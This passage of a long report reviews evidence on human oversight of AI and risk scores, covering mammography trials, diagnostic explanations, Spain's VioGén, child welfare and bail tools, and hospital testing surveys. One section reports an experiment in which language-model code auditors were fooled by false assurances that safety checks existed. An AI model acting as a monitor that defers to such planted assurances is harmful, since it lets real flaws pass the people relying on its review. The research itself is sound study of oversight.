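| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every answer. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and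 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

If an agency buys a system because it outperforms staff, and then has the same staff overrule it, the agency is therefore in the group where pairs of people and systems fell furthest short. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors may have been in this position. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

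Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older, non-generative software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two analyses agree closely even though their collections of studies hardly overlap. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the agents may have misread others.

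Only 171 of the 1,955 results (about 9%) came with a test of the AI alone. An organisation paying for reviewers needs that comparison to know whether they improve on the AI's decisions. The other results can show only whether people do better with AI than without it.

In the 2026 data, pairs of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams that worked by sequential hand-off. These findings need not conflict, because a sequential hand-off passes on the whole case instead of dividing it into parts.

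### Whether reviewers can learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that participants typically had about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only 10 papers included a condition in which participants were told the answers.

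Human-AI pairs did slightly better than the stronger partner alone when they had feedback (g of +0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (−0.17). The difference was larger where the AI also gave explanations (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), perhaps because an explanation helps only if people can find out how far to trust it. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 results and has a wide interval, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

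Even if Berger and colleagues are right, their argument is less encouraging for workplaces where reviewers rarely learn whether their decisions were correct. A radiologist who recalls a patient can look up the biopsy result, but a benefits officer who clears a flag may never learn whether the claim was honest, and so works under much the same conditions as the participants in the discouraging experiments.

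### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers have seldom measured the eventual outcomes of human review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from pairing people with AI, but that they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, is an exception.

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system, Transpara, decided how much human attention each examination got. Transpara scores an examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe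 what happened next:

| Risk score | Share of examinations | Who read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | About 70% | One radiologist |
| 8 or 9 | About 20% | One radiologist, first without and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | About 10% | Two radiologists, with the same marks |
| Highest of the 10s | About 1% | Two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false |

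Earlier studies of the same software version supported dividing the work this way. In those studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in examinations that scored 10, so a second reader had most to find there. The researchers let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone. They also planned a safety check partway through, which required the AI group to have more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women.

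At the interim check, after 80,000 women had been screened, radiologists had detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 per 1,000 in the control group. They had made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the reduction may be due to chance. The upper end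 of that interval was just within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is real but slightly overstates the procedure's benefit. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured this kind of overdiagnosis, or deaths.

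The trial also didn't test the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which did test AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9% more), and AI alone detected 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). Having a radiologist work with the AI therefore added little to detection, though these figures don't include any false alarms that the radiologist dismissed.

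The Swedish hospitals relied on the AI more than most organisations do, since they dropped the second reader for nine examinations in ten. But they did so where past data showed little risk, and they randomly assigned a control group that would have exposed a serious mistake. The trial is good evidence for relying on this version of the software in this programme, but weaker evidence elsewhere, because all the readings took place at one unit, on images from one make of machine. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that many Swedish regions have already started to adopt the method and that the bar to getting started is "rather low". Even if the software is easy to install, a hospital also needs to check how it scores the hospital's own patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer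 screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold of Google's mammography system when they ran it at 12 British sites.

### Deciding first

Swedish radiologists looked at each image before displaying the AI's marks. Psychologists call this sort of rule cognitive forcing. It makes people form their own view first, so they notice when the advice conflicts with it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The Swedish rule applied cognitive forcing only partly, because radiologists could see the overall risk score from the start.

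Deciding before seeing the system's answer takes extra time on every case, including the great majority where the system is right. It also does little for people who can't judge the case unaided, such as those in Beck and colleagues' experiment who didn't know the accounting rules. But it gives the organisation a record of unaided answers, which it needs to measure over-reliance.

### Explanations

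Explanations are meant to help reviewers by giving them something to check. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly change how well human-AI pairs performed. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, though this finding comes from comparing different experiments.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases either with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

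| Advice | Advice correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them catch the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason also made its diagnoses 5 points more accurate. Radiologists who accepted every diagnosis would have gained those 5 points without catching any errors, so the benefit of the explanation itself could be quite small. Showing two groups the same diagnoses, but only one group the reasoning, would have separated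 the two effects.

Liu and Gao also cite a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out. An officer can easily check a claim if the explanation names the payslip and the line where two figures disagree, but not if it says only that the claim resembles past frauds.

### Accountability

Another approach is to give people a stronger reason to check the automation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two flight-simulator studies, one of students and one of commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. This might only mean that careful people are more likely to feel accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots. This had no significant effect, and only pilots who reported an inner sense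 of responsibility did better.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. The evidence is weak because each group had only about 13 students.

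The details of a policy probably matter more than whether it mentions accountability. Many offices ask staff for written reasons when they override a system but not when they agree with it, which makes agreeing quicker and safer. An office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, so that an employee who followed a wrong flag might have to explain what they checked.

### Planted errors

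Planting cases with known errors in reviewers' ordinary work might improve their decisions as well as measure them. Reviewers who are told afterwards which errors they missed get the feedback that most experiments lacked. None of the trials described here measured how much planted errors improve later decisions, so the only evidence that they help is the indirect evidence about feedback.

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy takes only a modest number of planted errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 16 of 20 and another catches 4. The 95% intervals are roughly 56% to 94% and 6% to 44%, so the organisation can be confident that the first reviewer is better, but not yet that this reviewer catches at least the 63% of wrong flags needed to break even in the benefits example. If one case in every 100 has a planted error and a reviewer handles 50 cases a day, it takes about 40 working days to reach 20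 planted cases. The organisation must also remove these cases before anyone acts on them.

### The nudge trial

Accuracy cues show reviewers which recommendations to check more closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in language models diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

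The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group saw two additional cues. One was the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

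- Red meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but short of 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and came with a standard safety warning.

Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point gap between doctors given faulty advice and those given error-free advice in the earlier Lahore trial, which used a different model. It is also close to the 7.2 points that Spitzer and colleagues measured for step-by-step reasoning. This trial's result is easier to attribute to the remedy, because both groups could read the same recommendations.

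The score covers all six cases, so if the cues helped only on the three with errors, doctors gained about 15 points on those. But some of the gain may have come from doctors trusting the correct recommendations more. The trial also can't show which cue produced the gain. An organisation would want to know, because the general reminder costs almost nothing, while the coloured light requires three more model calls per case.

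More seriously, the light may not work on mistakes that the models make themselves. The researchers wrote the test errors, and a model may easily spot an error that it would never have made. If GPT-5.1 misdiagnosed a patient because of a gap in its medical knowledge, it might rate its own answer highly, and the other two models could share the gap. A doctor would then see a green light on a wrong diagnosis. Agreement between the models could make doctors more trusting without good reason, as agreement between sources did in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment.

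### Whether a second model can do the checking

If models can rate recommendations for a doctor, an agency might use them instead of people to review every case. A model can check thousands of files overnight, but it is useful only if it catches the first system's mistakes. Suppose a system makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases. If a checker catches 80% of them, 400 remain. If it misses half of the errors because it makes the same ones, and catches 80% of the other half, 1,200 remain.

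A checker may also defer to what it is told. Liu and Gao tested this on computer code, using pairs of functions, one with a real security flaw and the other its repaired version. They asked language models to judge each function with the help of notes from an automatic code analyser. Some notes were true, and others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations.

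False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. They were much less likely to dispute an assurance, which resembles a human omission error.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, worked on the first set of functions but failed on a new one. Liu and Gao had more success when a model checked each note against the code in a separate step and the auditor then saw which notes had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did no harm when they were true. For a second model, the gain was about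 half as large and not statistically significant.

A benefits agency could copy this design. If a file says that an applicant's income matches tax records, the reviewing model should compare the two in a separate step before it considers the whole claim. This works only if the evidence is available to check. The code contained everything needed to refute a false note, but a model that reads a forged payslip may have nothing to compare it with. The agency should also test the reviewing model with planted errors, including wrongly passed files, because a test with only false alarms would miss the kind of error that misled these models most.

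## Field studies of officials and professionals who use scores

Most of the people in the experiments and trials above judged invented or past cases, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Police officers, social workers and judges use scores to make decisions about real people, often with other cases waiting. Researchers can usually find out how often these officials follow a score, but it is much harder to find out how often they follow a wrong one.

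### VioGén

Spanish police have used software called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. It covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman, checks other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software gives some answers more weight than others and rates the risk of another attack as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

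The risk level largely determines how much protection the woman gets. A New York Times investigation, published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), found that women at the lower levels mainly got follow-up calls, those at higher levels got patrols, and those at extreme risk could get a 24-hour guard. Officers must check on a woman again within 30 days if she is at medium risk and within a week if she is at high risk, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

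Police also send the score to prosecutors and judges, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and her husband killed her about a month later.

Officers can raise a risk level they think is too low, but they accept the software's level about 95% of the time. Officials gave reporters that figure in 2024, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) attributes the same figure to a 2014 study. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers are leaving the judgment to the system.

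Like any overall rate of agreement, the figure can't show this without a record of how often officers left a level unchanged when the evidence contradicted it. Officers also choose the answers that produce the score, so they can influence it without overriding it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes child welfare workers in a state with strict rules who manipulated their risk tool. A Spanish officer who did the same would be counted as accepting the software's level.

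### Why the harm figures are not error rates

According to Spain's interior ministry, about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. The Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment, 55 of whom had negligible or low scores.

The 8% and 14% don't show how often the software was wrong, because even a correct rating of low risk leaves some chance of further harm. If "low" meant a one-in-seven chance, 14% would be almost exactly right. Some women don't report later attacks, so the true figures may be higher.

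Police protection makes VioGén's higher risk levels even harder to check. Suppose 100 women each have a 40% chance of another attack, VioGén correctly rates them all as high risk, and protection cuts the number attacked to ten. The records could then show a lower rate of harm among these women than among those rated low risk, even though the software was right about both groups. An auditor who saw only the outcomes couldn't tell a prevented attack from a false alarm.

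Killings are too rare for any tool to predict precisely. Partners or former partners killed 247 of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, or about 3 in 10,000. A tool that identified 90% of these women in advance and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would flag 222 women who were later killed and about 40,700 who were not. Only about one flag in 184 would be right, and police could not guard all the flagged women around the clock.

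The scores seem to have some value, even though 55 of the 98 victims were at the two lowest levels. About 83% of women with active cases are at those levels, so about 81 of the victims should have come from them if the scores had nothing to do with the danger. On these figures, partners killed women at medium risk or above at nearly four times the rate of women at lower levels, even though police gave the higher-risk women more protection. This estimate is rough, because the 83% is from 2024 and the judicial reports date from 2010 to 2022. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247, but the ministry has declined to disclose the scores of all 247 victims.

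Still, more than half of these victims were at the two lowest levels, where the policy gives little protection. Whether the police relied too much on the scores depends on what else they could have learned at the time. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in 2022, seven weeks after VioGén rated her at low risk. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the Times that police never interviewed them. In her case at least, officers seem to have accepted a low score without looking for evidence they could have found.

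### The ministry's defence and the 2025 overhaul

The ministry says that the murdered women's scores are misleading, because some of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. This is a fair objection to treating all 55 scores as mistakes. The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and calls it "incontestable" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence. But other changes in policing, or in which women go to the police, could have contributed to the fall. Even if police protection caused all of it, officers might have assigned that protection equally well without the software.

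An independent audit could help settle this, but the ministry has not allowed one. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and runs the ministry's research on gender violence, told the BBC that an audit could endanger the women whose cases are on record. He also dismissed Eticas's work because it did not use VioGén's data, which the ministry had not given to Eticas. Eticas points out that the system's developers did most of the published research on it.

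In January 2025 the government introduced VioGén 2. The new version has no bottom category and requires officers to enter more information, and some women will get personal protection plans, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Dropping the bottom category should stop a judge from reading "negligible" as "safe". It could also make the statistics look better without protecting anyone. If women who used to be classed as negligible risk are now classed as low risk, the rate of further harm among low-risk women will fall from 14% to between 8% and 14%, even if the same women are attacked. More complete information could improve the predictions, but the ministry had released no further technical details by August 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Spain* (2025).

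### Caseworkers who explained the score away

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. For a random selection of reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. The team was supposed to reach an initial decision, look at the score, and then make a final decision.

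Caseworkers accepted a score without question if it matched their decision. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." If a score clearly conflicted with their decision, they usually looked for reasons why it must be wrong, for example that it put too much weight on a family's history or on a parent's drinking. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the decision, and both times the team took further action because the score was high.

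Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The score did not use anything in the new report, so it could not reflect a recent injury or divorce. But some caseworkers wrongly thought that it counted parents' criminal records. They also looked for faults only in scores that differed from their own judgment, so they would have been unlikely to notice when both were wrong in the same way.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the scores and the teams' decisions, which they take as further evidence that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This is surprising, because if the scores and the caseworkers' judgements reflected the same danger, teams should have investigated high-scoring reports more often even without looking at the score. Perhaps they reflected different dangers, since a child can need a visit this week without being likely to enter care within two years.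 The sample was also small, and the results are compatible with a report scoring 20 having about three times the odds of being investigated as one scoring 1.

The transcripts don't show what happened to the children, so we can't tell whether the teams were right to set the scores aside. Even at a score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was only 35%. But failing to investigate can also be a serious mistake. Grimon and Mills note in *Better Together?* (2025) that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

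Scores have made more difference elsewhere. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly varied whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score for each of 4,752 child referrals. Showing the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, little change for the rest, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. This suggests that ignoring such scores can do harm, although reports may have fallen partly because some children no longer lived with the families that people had been reporting.

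### The fault in Allegheny County's tool

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what staff do with wrong scores. Hotline workers there used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. If the score for predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

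After the tool launched in August 2016, a fault made some database searches return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Most were the same or close, but some differed by more than ten points.

Staff often noticed the danger in cases that the tool had scored too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because after investigating, social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underscored group, compared with 15% of the others.

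Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. If they investigated 70% of the correctly labelled reports, the odds that a label was correct were only about 1.2 times as high among investigated reports as among all labelled reports. An incorrect label means only that the tool should have shown a lower score, so a family that should have scored 17 instead of 18 might still have needed a visit.

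The workers probably didn't realise that the tool was faulty. They listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, which the fault had not affected. A worker could therefore see previous reports that the tool had counted as zero. If the records had been wrong, the same mistake could have distorted both the worker's judgement and the tool's score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that having learned to do the job without a score also helped these workers. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the same fault, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated for it better. This weakens the suggestion but doesn't rule it out, because workers who have never done the job without a score might still do worse.

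Staff did pay some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of similar reports before. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

### Judges and pretrial scores

American courts provide better evidence, because some have given judges a score in randomly chosen cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether an arrested person can go free on a written promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or must deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail.

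Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the first randomised trial of such a tool. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. In the first year's data, which covered 1,891 cases, judges granted signature bonds in about 75% of cases whether or not they had seen the scores.

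Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used these interim data to compare the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations, including those that the judges never saw. Their counts give these rates of disagreement:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge disagreed without seeing it | Judge disagreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
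| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| All cases | 30% | 24% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 76% of the time, but the decisions of judges who did not see it also matched it about 70% of the time. The recommendation therefore changed only about one decision in 18. Spain has no comparable baseline for VioGén, so nobody knows how much of the 95% acceptance rate is due to deference.

The random design also helps with selective labels. A judge who sets cash bail prevents researchers from seeing what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Let T be the number of people in a group who would offend if they all got signature bonds, F the number who get one and do offend, and C the number who get cash bail. The number who get cash bail unnecessarily is then

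C − (T − F).

Nobody knows T, but random assignment makes it about the same in two groups of equal size, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. They can therefore tell whether the recommendations reduced errors without knowing the total number of errors judges made.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly improve judges' decisions. Judges were not clearly right when they overrode it, but following it every time would have been worse, mainly because judges would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

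Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, assessed judges in a large mid-Atlantic city less favourably. These judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The researchers compared each judge's performance with how the tool would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how other defendants would have behaved if released.

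About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The comparison held each judge's release rate fixed, so these results aren't explained by judges being stricter or more lenient than the tool.

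The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They were as experienced as their colleagues but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard a case in which someone awaiting trial had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for later defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

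The two studies seem to disagree about whether judges or tools do better because they tested different things. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted their tool to match each judge's release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in their bail study, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. A court could solve this by keeping the ranking and changing the threshold, which might do more good than telling judges to trust the tool more or less.

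### Why some workplaces defer more than others

Workload is the most obvious explanation for deference, but lack of time can't fully explain it. A Spanish police union told the Times that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 women, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they are busier. However, the Douglas County teams spent only 12 minutes on the average report, while police interviewed Escarraman for about five hours and still sent her home with a negligible score. Raising a woman's risk level also commits a busy police unit to more visits and patrols, so an officer may accept a low score to avoid work the unit has no time to do.

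Fear of blame can also make people follow a recommendation. Albright, an economist, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where courts already used algorithms when they began giving judges explicit recommendations in some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that judges feel safer releasing someone if they can share the blame for a mistake with the algorithm.

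The risk of blame can also make judges follow recommendations more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra deference doesn't seem to have improved decisions.

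Default settings affect how much effort it takes to disagree with a tool. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to close a case that had the mandatory label, and Sanz Gallardo notes that each VioGén level comes with a ready-made set of police measures. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the tool's advice switched from release to detention. Douglas County's tool showed a score and the predicted chance of removal at each score but recommended no decision, and caseworkers complained that scores in the middle of the range gave them no direction.

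Finally, people can correct a score only if they have evidence that doesn't depend on it. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the original records. A Spanish officer may have little besides the woman's own answers, which are also used to calculate the score. One woman, Luz, told the Times that she had been too afraid and ashamed to tell police everything, partly because she knew some of them personally. VioGén repeatedly rated her as low risk, until a specialist lawyer helped her and her rating rose to extreme. An officer who only reconsidered her original answers would probably have made the same mistake as the software. Interviewing neighbours or bringing in a trained psychologist would have been more likely to reveal the mistake.

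These workplaces differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each cause matters. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences police or courts. The ministry could start by having officers at randomly chosen stations record their own estimate of the risk before seeing the software's. This would show how often they would have agreed with the software anyway, and how often they gave up a higher estimate after seeing a low score.

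## Surveys and audits of what organisations check

An organisation can match its reliance to a system's accuracy only if someone has measured that accuracy on the organisation's own cases. American hospitals have answered survey questions about this kind of testing since 2023, and the Dutch national auditor has examined government algorithms for several years.

### American hospitals

Every year the American Hospital Association, the industry's trade body, asks hospitals about their computer systems. In 2023 it added questions about predictive AI, which includes software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), of the US health department, analysed the answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health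 records, up from 66% a year earlier. These hospitals reported the following checks:

| Check on the hospital's own data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
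| Monitoring after introduction, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but more hospitals tested most of what they used. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) independently analysed the same surveys in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and got almost identical figures.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, which leaves about 3% that answered "none". The survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. Another department may have run tests without telling that person, but then the person in charge of the software wasn't using the results.

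Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model can't ask the developer how it was tested. Part of the rise may be due to a change in the wording of an earlier question about AI use between the two surveys.

### Why one survey gave both 61% and 80%

In January 2025 Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues reported that, in the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). The government's figures for 2023 were higher, at 80% and 73%.

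Nong's team probably counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. The government's figures by that stricter measure are 63% and 44%, almost the same as Nong's. Nong also used the "most or all" measure in a later paper with two government researchers, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Small differences in how the two teams handled missing answers could explain the remaining two points.

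The health-policy podcast Tradeoffs, in *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), said that "only 61%" of hospitals using AI tested it for accuracy. That figure counts hospitals that tested most of their models. About half of the other 39% had tested some of theirs, but a listener could easily conclude that they had tested none. The 80% figure can mislead in the other direction, because it includes any hospital that tested even one model out of twenty. The stricter measure is more informative, but it counts every model equally, so a hospital could meet it by testing nine scheduling models and skipping the one that predicts sepsis.

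### What counts as a test

The survey asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated for accuracy "using data from your hospital or health system". It didn't ask how many cases the hospital used, who decided the right answers, or whether the test was done before doctors started relying on the model. A quick look at 50 patient files would count, and so would a study of 38,000 hospital stays like the one that found Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly. A hospital in a large group could also count a test done at another hospital in the group, even one with very different patients.

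More importantly, the survey had no questions about what the tests found or what the hospital did about it. A hospital that found its model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and kept using it would count as having tested for accuracy. If the answers are truthful and representative, the figures are therefore an upper limit on how many hospitals adjust their reliance to local error rates.

The hospitals that replied may not be representative. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't reply tended to be smaller, more rural and less likely to belong to a group. Both teams gave extra weight to replies from under-represented kinds of hospital. This can't correct for differences in how careful hospitals are, and those that never check their software may also be less likely to complete a long survey about it.

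Nong had earlier conducted interviews at 13 academic medical centres. She told Tradeoffs that some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described considering equity when they evaluated tools. These are large hospitals with research staff, so practice at smaller ones probably varies at least as much.

### Where hospitals test least

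Independent hospitals test much less than those in a group, but they also use less predictive AI. Multiplying Chang and colleagues' 2024 figures gives the share of all hospitals that use it without having tested most of it for accuracy:

| | Use predictive AI | Of these, tested all or most for accuracy | Use it without testing most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| Part of a group | 86% | 76% | 21% |

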